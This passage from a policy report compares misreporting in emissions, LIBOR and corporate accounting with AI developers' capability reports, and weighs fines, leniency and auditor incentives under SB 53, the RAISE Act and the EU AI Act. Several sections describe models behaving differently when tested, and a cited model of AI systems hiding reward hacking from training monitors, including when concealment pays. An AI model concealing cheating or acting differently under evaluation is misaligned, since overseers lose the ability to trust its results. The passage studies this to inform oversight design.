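These figures are in log points, which approximate percentages for small changes. The largest, 50.9, is a fall of about 40%. Satellite measurements broadly matched the reported improvement where the new limit was easier to meet. The plants facing the strictest limit reported the largest improvement, but the satellite detected none there.

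The key-region result rests on few plants, and the satellite estimate has a margin of error of about 20 points. The satellite data are therefore consistent with a modest improvement, but not with one as large as the plants reported. Karplus and colleagues found no sign that nearby factories had increased their emissions enough to hide an improvement that large. They also found that plants in key regions reported much better compliance after gaps in their data, which lasted 19 days on average. Falsified readings would explain this pattern, but so would a company shifting production to boilers without monitors, which is closer to threshold avoidance than to lying.

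Many plants also reported exceeding the limit. In the key regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit fell from 100% to about half when the new limit took effect. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was far from universal but may have increased as compliance became more expensive. Penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than penalties for exceeding the limit, so plants that couldn't comply had an incentive to falsify their data.

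### The coal samples that nobody took

China's national carbon market, which opened in July 2021, gave power companies another reason to falsify data. Companies that emitted more carbon dioxide needed more allowances, and they calculated their emissions partly from the carbon content of their coal. A company that didn't have its coal sampled every month had to use a standard value. S&P Global (2022) explains that this value was high, so some companies falsified coal samples or reports to avoid it.

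Between October and December 2021, the environment ministry sent out 31 inspection teams, which tested coal themselves and checked companies' forms, Dialogue Earth reports. In March 2022, the ministry named four private firms that power companies and officials had relied on for testing, advice or verification. It accused them of different things, as a correction to Reuters' *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data* stresses. According to China Daily (2022), the ministry said that:

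- Liaoning Dongmei, a testing firm, had issued monthly reports for companies that hadn't supplied monthly samples.
- Employees of Qingdao Xinuo had merely "walked around" on site visits.
- At SinoCarbon, people had signed verification reports without taking part in the work, and the firm had ignored falsified test reports and obvious errors in calculation.

The fourth firm, Zhongtan Nengtou, had already been accused in July 2021 of falsifying data and helping companies manipulate theirs, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*.

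SinoCarbon had helped the ministry design the national market, according to China Policy's *cracking down on carbon cowboys*, and it promised to correct its failings. It also told S&P Global that the government's new measures would reduce the incentive for fraud. In one of these measures, the ministry lowered the standard value for coal in June 2022.

The standard value resembled the rule from disclosure theory that readers should assume the worst about missing information. That rule works in Grossman's and Milgrom's models because companies can't lie. In the emissions case, companies could forge the evidence, and an unfavourable assumption encouraged some of them to do so. An AI regulator that treated every missing test as failed could get the same result, unless it could check that the reported tests had really happened.

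The verifiers should have prevented this, but an outside firm's signature added little when the people who signed hadn't checked. In China, the ministry uncovered the problem by taking its own samples. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether changing how auditors are chosen and paid makes them more honest.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Carmakers knew the official test in advance, and AI developers usually know even more about theirs, because they choose many of the tests and decide how hard to try to get the model's best performance. A regulator could adapt the EPA's response to AI by keeping some tasks secret and varying them from one model to the next, so that developers couldn't prepare for them. The regulator would need access to the model and staff who could get its best performance, which is harder than testing a car on the road.

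A language model can also behave differently in a test, but it may have learned during training to tell tests from ordinary use, without its developer intending or knowing about it. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the test, so investigators could look for the code and question the people who wrote it. A gap between test results and real use is therefore weaker evidence against an AI developer than it was against Volkswagen. The customised version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena is more like the cars with taped seams, because Meta chose to submit it, though Meta was trying to raise its score.

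How easily outsiders can check a developer's claims depends mostly on whether the model has been released. Anyone can buy access to a released model, just as the West Virginia team could obtain three ordinary cars to test. The outside researchers who repeated Meta's cybersecurity tests made a similar check. A model that a company keeps for its own use is more like a car that never leaves the factory. Outsiders can detect a power station's smoke without the owner's cooperation, but an internal model leaves no such trace unless something goes wrong, as it did at Hugging Face.

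The largest difference between emissions and AI capability is that emissions are a physical quantity, while capability has no agreed unit. A gram of nitrogen oxides is the same in CARB's laboratory and on a Californian highway, so "15 to 35 times the limit" has a definite meaning. There is no comparable way to state how far a model's ability in biology exceeds a limit. The score on Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability rose almost fivefold when the company allowed several attempts, and both scores were correct.

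Even with a physical unit of measurement, regulators had to decide which driving conditions counted. One of the Volkswagens averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, yet it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed. Once regulators had chosen the conditions, any competent laboratory could repeat the measurement. With AI, a second evaluator who gets a lower score than the developer may have tried less hard. A higher score is more informative, since a score is usually a lower bound on capability, but it doesn't show that the developer knew the model could do better.

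Training compute is closer to emissions because it has a unit and the laws set numerical thresholds for it, although crossing one brings extra duties and isn't an offence. But outsiders can only estimate compute roughly. Volkswagen's cars were so far over the limit that a 30% error in the instruments wouldn't have hidden the violation. An outside estimate of compute might catch a developer that reported a tenth of what it used, but not one that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold.

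## What financial misreporting shows

Financial reports are more like capability reports than emissions reports are, because they often contain a company's own judgement, whereas emissions are a physical quantity. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, relied almost entirely on such judgement. Each working day, large banks stated the interest rate at which they could borrow from other banks, and the average determined payments on loans, mortgages and other contracts. At one time, an estimated $400 trillion of contracts referred to it, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024). During the financial crisis, some banks understated their rates to look financially sound. Traders also pushed the reported rates up or down for profit.

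### How one bank could move the rate

The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, asked each participating bank what interest rate it would pay to borrow a reasonable amount just before 11 a.m. A bank could answer without having borrowed anything that day. An employee known as a submitter chose the rate after assessing the market. Sixteen banks submitted rates for dollar loans. Thomson Reuters discarded the four highest and four lowest, averaged the other eight, and published the result along with each bank's rate.

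Discarding the highest and lowest submissions limited how far one bank could move LIBOR. Suppose the 16 banks submit 4.86%, 4.87% and so on up to 5.01%, so that the middle eight average 4.935%. If the bank at 4.94% submits 4.80% instead, 4.89% replaces 4.94% in the average and LIBOR falls by 0.00625 percentage points. Submitting an even lower figure would not reduce LIBOR any further.

A change that small could still be worth a lot. In March 2006, a trader at Barclays asked for a low three-month rate on a day when the desk had about $80 billion of contracts due to reset. On that amount, a fall of 0.00625 percentage points for three months is worth $1.25 million. Referring to rates of 4.90% and 4.91%, the submitter replied to another trader on the desk, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting".

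That exchange comes from the *Final Notice* (2012) that the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, issued when it fined Barclays. The regulator counted at least 173 requests about dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009. In a sample of 111, Barclays' submissions matched the request about 70% of the time. Some would have matched by chance, but one submitter admitted moving his figures by one or two hundredths of a percentage point. He also thought Barclays could still have borrowed at the rates he gave, and that kind of defence later mattered in court.

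### Why banks understated their costs in the crisis

From the second half of 2007, banks almost stopped lending to each other for longer than overnight, so they had few real loans on which to base their Libor submissions. Each bank's submission was public, and a high one suggested that lenders distrusted the bank. In September 2007, Bloomberg published an article about what was happening at Barclays, whose submissions were the highest in three currencies.

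Senior managers worried about such coverage, and managers below them told submitters to lower their figures. On 29 November, a submitter saw one-month dollar loans offered at 5.60% and planned to submit 5.50%. Colleagues on a conference call overruled him, and Barclays submitted 5.30%. The following March, the regulator asked what Barclays was paying for one-year funding. The submitter had intended to say LIBOR plus 0.20 percentage points, but after a manager objected, Barclays told the regulator it was paying LIBOR.

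Barclays believed that other banks were understating their borrowing costs by more than it was, and its own three-month dollar figure was still among the four highest, or tied with them, on 89% of days. If most of a panel reports too low, a formula that drops the extremes discards the highest figures, which are the most accurate. An AI regulator that judged each developer's test results against its competitors' could likewise dismiss the most accurate results if most developers misreported in the same direction.

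Publishing LIBOR submissions made misreporting worse, because banks understated their borrowing costs to influence how the public saw them. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, by contrast, a public audience can keep a speaker honest.

### How market prices raised suspicion

On 16 April 2008, the Wall Street Journal reported bankers' doubts about LIBOR, and the British Bankers' Association said it had brought forward a review. The next day, the three-month dollar rate rose from 2.7335% to 2.8175%, its biggest rise since August 2007 (Mollenkamp 2008, *Libor Surges After Scrutiny Does, Too*). The banks' finances had not obviously changed overnight, although one bank said it was following the futures market.

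In May, the Journal compared each bank's submissions with the price of insurance against that bank defaulting. If lenders thought a bank was getting riskier, both should have risen. Citigroup had the largest gap, 0.83 percentage points, according to CJR's *Opening Bell* (2008). The newspaper acknowledged that the gaps didn't prove anyone had lied. Insurance prices reflect the risk of default, but a bank's borrowing costs also depend on how scarce cash is.

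*Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies* (King and Lewis, 2020) later separated the two influences, using data from 2007 to 2013 and a model of why banks misreport. King and Lewis estimate that misreporting lowered the published dollar rate by up to 0.35 percentage points at the height of the crisis, or $3,500 a year on a $1 million loan. The estimate depends on their model, but a version that assumed honest reports fitted the data much worse.

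The price comparisons gave officials a reason to investigate, but the most direct evidence against Barclays came from emails, instant messages and recorded telephone calls. An implausibly low test score might similarly prompt an investigation of an AI developer, but investigators would need the developer's internal messages to establish whether anyone had lowered the score deliberately.

### Large settlements and failed prosecutions

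To settle Libor manipulation cases, Barclays paid about $450 million in 2012, UBS paid $1.5 billion later that year, and Deutsche Bank agreed to pay $2.5 billion in 2015, according to domain-b's *Deutsche Bank to pay record $2.5 bn to settle Libor manipulation* (2015). Law Journal Newsletters (2022) puts the total that global banks paid at about $8.5 billion.

Prosecutors had much less lasting success against individuals. In January 2022, an American appeals court reversed the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors hadn't shown that the bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it submitted (Justia's *United States v. Connolly* (2022)).

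The UK Supreme Court reached a related conclusion in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025). It held that a submission was an opinion, and that a submitter could often choose from a range of defensible figures. A submission was false only if the submitter didn't really hold that opinion, which was for the jury to decide. At Tom Hayes's trial, the judge had told jurors that, as a matter of law, a rate chosen with trading profit in mind could not be honest. The court quashed the convictions of Hayes and Carlo Palombo, though it found "ample evidence" on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted Hayes.

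On 7 October 2026, the Court of Appeal quashed five more convictions for rigging interest rates. The British investigation had led to nine convictions and 11 acquittals in all (ABC News (2026), in *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed*). Two days later, the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, who had pleaded guilty (Harris-Davison (2026), in *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*), bringing the total quashed to eight of the nine.

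A developer that picks the most convenient of several defensible tests could use the same defence. Scores from one attempt per task and from 16 attempts can both be accurate, so a prosecutor would have to show that the developer didn't believe its own conclusion. The regulator had an easier case against Barclays because its rules also covered how the bank produced its figures. Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009, and the regulator could penalise the bank for that without proving any single rate false. SB 53 partly addresses this problem of proof by requiring a good-faith statement to be reasonable as well as sincere.

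LIBOR ended on 30 September 2024. Its replacements rely on records of real transactions. In Britain, the main one is an average of what banks pay to borrow overnight. It is harder to distort, but it doesn't measure what a bank would pay for a three-month loan, because there were too few of those loans to measure. An AI regulator that relied on computing bills instead of test scores would face a similar trade-off, because its records would be better but would measure something other than capability.

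### Too few small losses

Company accounts show how people use a little discretion when they are close to a target. Profits vary a great deal between companies, so a chart of them should be fairly smooth, with about as many companies just below zero as just above. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found too few American companies with small losses and too many with small profits. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies heading for a small loss managed to report a profit instead, and that 8% to 12% of those heading for a small fall in earnings managed to report a rise.

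A company can avoid reporting a small loss without forging any invoices. Profit depends on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and a company facing a $1 million loss can make a slightly more optimistic estimate. It can also change its operations. In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury found signs that companies with small profits had done this to avoid a loss, for instance by offering discounts to bring sales forward or by cutting research spending. The accounts that result from such changes are accurate, so this is closer to threshold avoidance than to underreporting.

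Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap at zero. If optimistic estimates were responsible, companies with small profits should show more of them than companies with small losses, but a later comparison didn't find that difference. Other critics blamed the way these studies select companies and adjust profits for company size. Burgstahler and Chuk (2014) defend the original interpretation, partly because the gap is larger where meeting the target matters more, which a statistical quirk wouldn't obviously produce. The gap is therefore good evidence that companies manage their results, but it doesn't reliably show how many of them break the law.

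### Enron and its auditor

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in late 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

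An auditor that also sells consulting to a company could lose both the audit and the consulting work if it refuses to approve the accounts. It is uncertain how much the consulting influenced Enron's auditor, since the $25 million audit fee was already a strong reason to keep Enron happy. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts.

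Andersen didn't survive the scandal. Its clients, about a fifth of large listed American companies, all had to find new auditors.

### How much fraud stays hidden

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) uses Andersen's collapse to study how much fraud goes undetected, which researchers normally can't measure. After Enron, many people had reason to look closely at Andersen's former clients. The new auditors didn't want to inherit a scandal, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) wanted to find the next one.

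The published version, from 2023, compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It covers misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The method needs two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed everything they had done. The detection rate in normal conditions is then:

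detection rate = share of other companies exposed / share of former Andersen clients exposed

If fraud is exposed at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, normal scrutiny exposes one fraud in three. The share of companies committing fraud is then the share exposed in ordinary times divided by that detection rate.

| Kind of misconduct | Detection rate | Large companies later exposed, average year | Estimated total if one case in three comes to light |
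|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 29% | Just under 1% | 2.5% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% | 13.5% | 41% |
| Securities fraud alleged in investor lawsuits | 47% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 52% | 2.6% | 8% |

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate of the detection rate is one-third, with a range of 24% to 45%. Their main conclusion is that about 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud in an average year between 1998 and 2005, with a range of 7% to 14%. The 41% figure includes much less serious misreporting.

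The first assumption holds up fairly well. On eight measures, Andersen's clients looked no more dishonest before the collapse than other companies, and the difference in exposed misconduct disappeared again after 2003. So Andersen was probably no worse than its competitors. But this doesn't show that selling consulting to audit clients is harmless, because those competitors did it too.

The second assumption is certainly too strong, since even suspicious auditors miss some fraud. That would mean detection is rarer and fraud more common than estimated. The estimates could also err in the other direction, because a nervous new auditor might insist on correcting accounts that were merely debatable, which would make normal scrutiny look weaker than it was.

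The 10% figure also depends on applying the one-third rate to investor lawsuits. With the 47% rate estimated from the lawsuits themselves, it would be about 7%. Dyck and colleagues argue that 47% is too high, because a new auditor is unlikely to uncover something like secret price-fixing. The sample is also small, with only 63 lawsuits and 21 frauds exposed by auditors. The 2014 draft estimated that one fraud in four was detected and that one company in seven committed fraud. It is therefore safer to conclude that most fraud stays hidden than to rely on any exact figure. "Fraud" is also used loosely here, because companies usually settle such lawsuits before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

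If a company that commits fraud has a one-in-three chance of getting caught, the penalty must be at least three times the gain to deter it, or at least twice the gain if the company also loses what it gained.

### What AI reporting lacks

The one-third rate comes from a system with much better tools for catching false reports, so we can't simply multiply the known complaints against AI developers by three.

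Accountants follow common standards, so two of them should calculate similar profits from the same records. They also use double entry, recording every transaction in two places. A company that invents a $10 million sale must also show $10 million in cash or money owed, and an auditor can ask the bank or the customer about it. A developer that reports a low biology score doesn't have to make a matching entry elsewhere. Courts have also spent about a century working out when a financial statement is misleading, but no court appears to have applied SB 53's ban to a capability report.

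If two-thirds of corporate fraud went undetected despite all this, regulators probably do not catch most misreporting about AI capability now. Misreporting could be easier to detect in AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, journalists watch them closely, and several employees have publicly resigned over safety.

The small number of developers makes statistical detection harder, though. The method that revealed the missing small losses needs thousands of reports and a target that everyone can see, and frontier AI rarely has either. The auditors that developers are due to hire under the White House accord may well find old errors, but six companies are too few to estimate a detection rate as the Andersen comparison did.

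A regulator can still use the earnings evidence to decide what to inspect. A slightly hopeful estimate can hide a small loss but not a huge one. Similarly, a few more or fewer attempts could change the rating of a model near a danger threshold but not one far above it. Results just under a threshold therefore deserve the closest inspection, which should cover any tests that the developer ran but left out of its report.

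## Fines, officer liability and leniency for self-reporting

Closer inspection makes a false report more likely to be discovered. Whether that deters a developer also depends on the penalty, which differs greatly under the laws of California, New York and the EU.

### What a false report can cost

| Law | Maximum fine | Misstatements that attract it | What the authority must show |
|---|---|---|---|
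| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the developer's framework | No proof of knowledge needed; good faith is a defence if the statement was also reasonable |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as in California | The same as in California |
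| New York, disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | False details of names, addresses or owners that the developer fails to correct | That the information is false |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to the Commission | Intent or negligence |

The penalty clauses in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in SB 53 also cover missing documents, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses access to a model. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for misleading national authorities, but the Commission itself supervises general-purpose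 models.

The state fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Both states forbid smaller frontier developers to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but neither act sets a fine for it. Davis Polk probably meant this gap when it observed that New York's ban lacks enforcement, because the penalty clause does cover such statements by large developers.

Legislators in both states had considered maximum fines at least ten times as high. In California, amendments to address opponents' concerns cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith defence and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York's original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends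 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### Good faith and knowledge

If a law punishes only those who "knowingly" make a false statement, the authority has to prove that the speaker knew it was false. That is difficult when the statement is a judgement about a model's abilities, as the LIBOR prosecutors found with judgements about interest rates. Neither state's ban includes the word "knowingly", so the attorney general only has to show that a statement was materially false or misleading.

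The difference matters most for a developer that believes its own false report after one careless test. A law requiring knowledge would probably not penalise that developer, but the good-faith defence in California and New York would not protect it. The EU's negligence standard should also make it liable.

Courts often expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies, so a developer may have to produce its test records to show that its testing was reasonable. The attorney general would then see records that the state has no routine right to inspect under SB 53.

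### How likely detection has to be

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, about what Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026. One of its models would bring in 1% of that, or $170 million a quarter. An honest report would delay the model's release by two weeks for extra safeguards, costing the developer about $26 million in revenue ($170 million × 2/13).

If detection forfeits the gain, a false report doesn't pay when p(G + F) ≥ G. With G at $26 million and F at $1 million, p has to be at least 26/27, or 96%. The same calculation for other fines gives:

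| Fine | Detection needed if the developer forfeits the gain | Detection needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; New York, first violation) | 96% | Even certain detection is not enough |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | 90% | Even certain detection is not enough |
| $10 million (California's earlier proposal) | 72% | Even certain detection is not enough |
| $30 million (New York's original maximum for later violations) | 47% | 87% |
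| $2.04 billion (3% of $68 billion in annual revenue) | 1.3% | 1.3% |

These figures are illustrative. Revenue overstates profit, and a delay may postpone some sales without losing them. But even if the developer would have kept only 40% of the $26 million, the $1 million fine would still require a 91% chance of detection to deter misreporting. The table also leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which could easily cost more than a state fine. A state could allege several violations in one case, though SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them.

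The European figure overstates how strongly the fine would deter a fast-growing company, because the Commission calculates the maximum from turnover in the preceding financial year, not from the latest quarter's turnover multiplied by four. If the developer had earned $5 billion in that year, the maximum fine would be $150 million, and the chance of detection needed to deter misreporting would be about 15%. The Commission must also keep fines proportionate, and the Court of Justice can reduce them.

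Lying is also harder to deter when the model is more important to the company. If the model brings in 40% of revenue, a two-week delay costs about $1 billion. A $1 million fine then deters lying only if detection is at least 99.9% likely, and even the $2.04 billion fine requires detection to be at least 34% likely. A fine based on the company's total revenue stays the same however much the company gains from a particular lie.

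The EU's time limit on fines helps somewhat. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission has five years to impose a fine. An investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. If misreporting has a 5% chance of being exposed each quarter, the chance of exposure within five years is 64%.

### Why a larger fine can encourage hiding

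A developer may discover after publishing a report that it was wrong, and that its earlier testing was too careless for the good-faith defence. It can own up and pay a penalty S, or stay silent and risk paying S plus an extra penalty H for the concealment. Silence costs p(S + H) on average, so owning up is cheaper only when:

H ≥ S(1 − p)/p

At a one-in-ten chance of detection, H has to be at least nine times S. If S is $1 million, an extra penalty of $9 million is enough. If legislators raise S to $100 million, H has to rise to $900 million. If they leave H at $9 million, silence becomes more attractive. The higher fine would still discourage some careless reports, so its overall effect depends on how many errors developers make anyway.

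Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, finds a related problem in a mathematical model of AI systems in training. A monitor looks for cheating, such as passing a programming test without doing the task, and the training process withholds the reward when the monitor finds some. Concealed cheating pays better than open cheating when:

d(open) − d(concealed) > c

Here d is the probability that the monitor detects each kind of cheating, and c is the cost of concealment as a share of the reward. When the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, concealment is worthwhile if it costs less than 60% of the reward. A fine equal to the reward doubles that limit to 120%, so more expensive concealment becomes worthwhile.

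A large enough fine can still make concealed cheating unprofitable, but only if the monitor flags cheating more often than honest work. Suppose the system can't solve the task honestly, and cheating and hiding it together cost 15% of the reward. If the monitor flags 30% of cheating, the fine must exceed 1.8 times the reward when no honest work is flagged, and 5.5 times the reward when 20% of honest work is flagged. No fine is large enough when 30% of honest work is flagged.

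In Hochberg's model, a penalty restores honest work on tasks the system is confident it can solve, but leads to concealment on tasks where it is less confident. The Chinese power stations fit this pattern, since the clearest sign of false readings came from plants facing the strictest limit. But the model is only an analogy for companies, because managers can have scruples and can anticipate a penalty before they have paid one.

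Hochberg also acknowledges that the conditions remain untested for language models. In public training runs he reanalysed, the share with deceptive solutions fell as penalties rose, from 72% with no penalty to 14% with the largest. This result gives regulators little reason to prefer small fines, but a large fine should work much better if they can also detect concealment.

Hochberg considers two alternatives to relying on a penalty alone. One is to remove the reward for cheating, even when the cheating goes undetected. A regulator could come close to this by requiring the same safeguards for every model within a set range of a danger threshold. Developers would then gain nothing from a slightly lower score, though they would have a reason to stay just outside the range. The other is to reward honest admissions that a task can't be done, and to check a sample of them. The nearest equivalent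 for companies is leniency for self-reporting.

### Lower penalties for owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that a lower penalty for self-reporters need not weaken deterrence. Suppose a violation carries a $200 million fine and a one-in-ten chance of detection, so the expected fine is $20 million. If the authority charges violators who come forward $19 million, they will prefer to report themselves. A company considering the violation then expects to pay $19 million instead of $20 million, so it is deterred almost as much as before. The authority saves the cost of investigating those who confess, and with AI, it would also learn about dangerous models sooner.

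A discount for self-reporting is a useful incentive only if the full fine is large. With a $1 million fine and the same 10% chance of detection, hiding an infringement costs $100,000 on average, and a developer that confessed might spend more than that on lawyers. With the EU's maximum fine of $2.04 billion, hiding would cost $204 million on average, which leaves room for a meaningful discount. But the Commission's procedural rules for AI contain no leniency scheme. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of an infringement when it sets a fine, so a company that confessed early might pay less, but it couldn't know in advance how much less.

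The best evidence that leniency works comes from cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, estimated that the American leniency programme introduced in 1993 reduced cartel formation by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%. These estimates depend on a model, since nobody can count undiscovered cartels. The result may also not transfer well to AI, because each cartel member fears that another will confess first, whereas a developer that misreports alone has no partner who could confess.

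The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement or if they received immunity for what they disclosed. Leniency therefore seems to work best alongside inspections.

### Safe harbours for incident reports

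A safe harbour protects someone from punishment on stated conditions. In American aviation, pilots and others can report dangerous events in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The scheme has collected more than two million reports since 1976. Its effect on safety is hard to isolate because aircraft, training and traffic control improved over the same period.

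California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which may reassure a developer worried about rivals or newspapers, but neither state gives developers immunity for what they report. New York's oversight office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue the developer, and SB 53 does not stop California's attorney general from using a report as evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to disclose only the short statement that the law requires.

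*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends clear safe harbours for outsiders who evaluate models, but these would not protect a developer that reports its own incident. California may have an opportunity to add that protection, since OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

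A safe harbour for developers could cover incidents that they report promptly and completely, before the regulator hears of them from anyone else. It should leave victims free to sue and keep the penalties for false reports, or a company could gain protection by filing a misleading report. The safe harbour would probably be most useful for near misses, which the law mostly doesn't require developers to report and which no victim is likely to reveal. Hochberg suggests that such reports state how long the developer took to detect the problem, how it fixed it, and whether an independent check confirmed the fix. Those details would help the regulator distinguish a repaired model from one that had learned to hide its behaviour.

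### Making executives sign

A $1 million fine means little to a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, but an executive has to serve a prison sentence personally. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company must certify its regular financial reports. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the law's requirements risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. For a wilful violation, the maximums are $5 million and 20 years.

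The evidence that certification improves reporting is mixed. In 2002, the SEC ordered executives of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no clear reaction from investors. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated accounting estimates less but changed their operations more to reach profit targets. The act also brought in many other reforms, and the Enron scandal had already made auditors more suspicious, so these changes can't be attributed to certification alone.

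Proving what an executive knew is also hard. Richard Scrushy, former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to taking part in its fraud.

Neither California nor New York requires an executive to certify a capability report. According to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, New York's original act required developers to make a senior officer responsible for compliance. The final act requires developers only to provide contacts to answer the government's questions.

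If legislators added a certification requirement, its wording would matter. An executive who had avoided hearing about unfavorable tests could honestly sign "to my knowledge, this model is below the threshold." It would be harder to sign a false statement that the report lists every relevant test the company ran, with the number of attempts and any objections from the staff who ran it. Investigators could check that statement against the company's logs without having to determine how dangerous the model was.

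### Keeping a model off the market

Under its July 2026 rules, the European Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. If misleading information led it to close a case, it can reopen the case.

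Unlike a fixed fine, a market ban costs the developer more when the model is more valuable. If 25% of a model's sales are in the EU, eight weeks off that market would cost as much revenue as a two-week delay worldwide, whether the model earns $170 million a quarter or $7 billion. But a ban also hurts customers who rely on the model, so officials may hesitate to use it. It is no threat to a developer that keeps the model for its own use.

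New York's law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which seems to create a similar power. But the specific penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, which comes to $365,000 a year before those fees.

The Volkswagen case suggests that the threat of losing access to a market can make a company confess. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted using a defeat device only when it became clear that regulators wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel cars until it explained their emissions. The threat was strong partly because the regulators already had road tests that contradicted Volkswagen's account, so they knew what to ask about.

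### Which requirements a regulator can enforce

A regulator could also design market entry so that only developers with compliant models find it worthwhile. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is possible if developers know more about their models than the regulator does. Each developer pays a fee to enter and chooses a licence whose value depends on how its model performs in tests. The regulator wants licences that lose money on average for every non-compliant developer but are profitable for every compliant one.

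The paper proves that such a scheme exists if and only if the set of non-compliant patterns of results is closed and convex. The set is closed if it includes its own boundary, and convex if any random mixture of non-compliant patterns is also non-compliant.

Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse more than 60% of dangerous requests in each of two areas, biology and hacking. One model refuses 90% of the biology requests and 50% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of them at random will refuse about 70% in both areas and pass. The provider has improved neither model, and a user who keeps trying will soon reach the one that is weaker in the area they are asking about.

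Requiring the two refusal rates to average more than 75% avoids this problem. Each model, and any mixture of them, averages 70%, so all of them fail. But a model that refused 100% of biology requests and 55% of hacking requests would pass, which the regulator might not want.

A regulator therefore usually cannot perfectly enforce a checklist that a provider must pass in full. It can also forbid every mixture of failing models, but that will exclude some providers that meet the original rule. In the refusal example, it would have to reject a model that refused 70% of both kinds of request, because that model's results would look the same as the mixture's.

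The theorem applies to results the regulator observes itself, and it assumes that providers know how their models perform and maximise expected profit. A frontier developer usually runs its own tests, so it can change the results before the regulator sees them. No schedule of fees and licences can correct for that unless someone the developer doesn't control runs or checks the tests.

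## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Hiring an outside auditor doesn't help much if the developer can choose the auditor, set its fee and replace it. Suppose an evaluation firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If an unfavorable report led the developer to replace the firm, the firm would lose $1 million. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of exposure, an honest report is the better financial choice only if exposure would cost the firm more than $20 million, which is probably more than a small firm has to lose. Enron's auditor had far more at stake, since Enron paid it $52 million in a single year.

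If someone other than the developer assigns the auditor, the auditor no longer loses its next contract for writing an unwelcome report. The developer could still offer a bribe, but that is much riskier than quietly hiring a different firm next year.

### The Gujarat experiment

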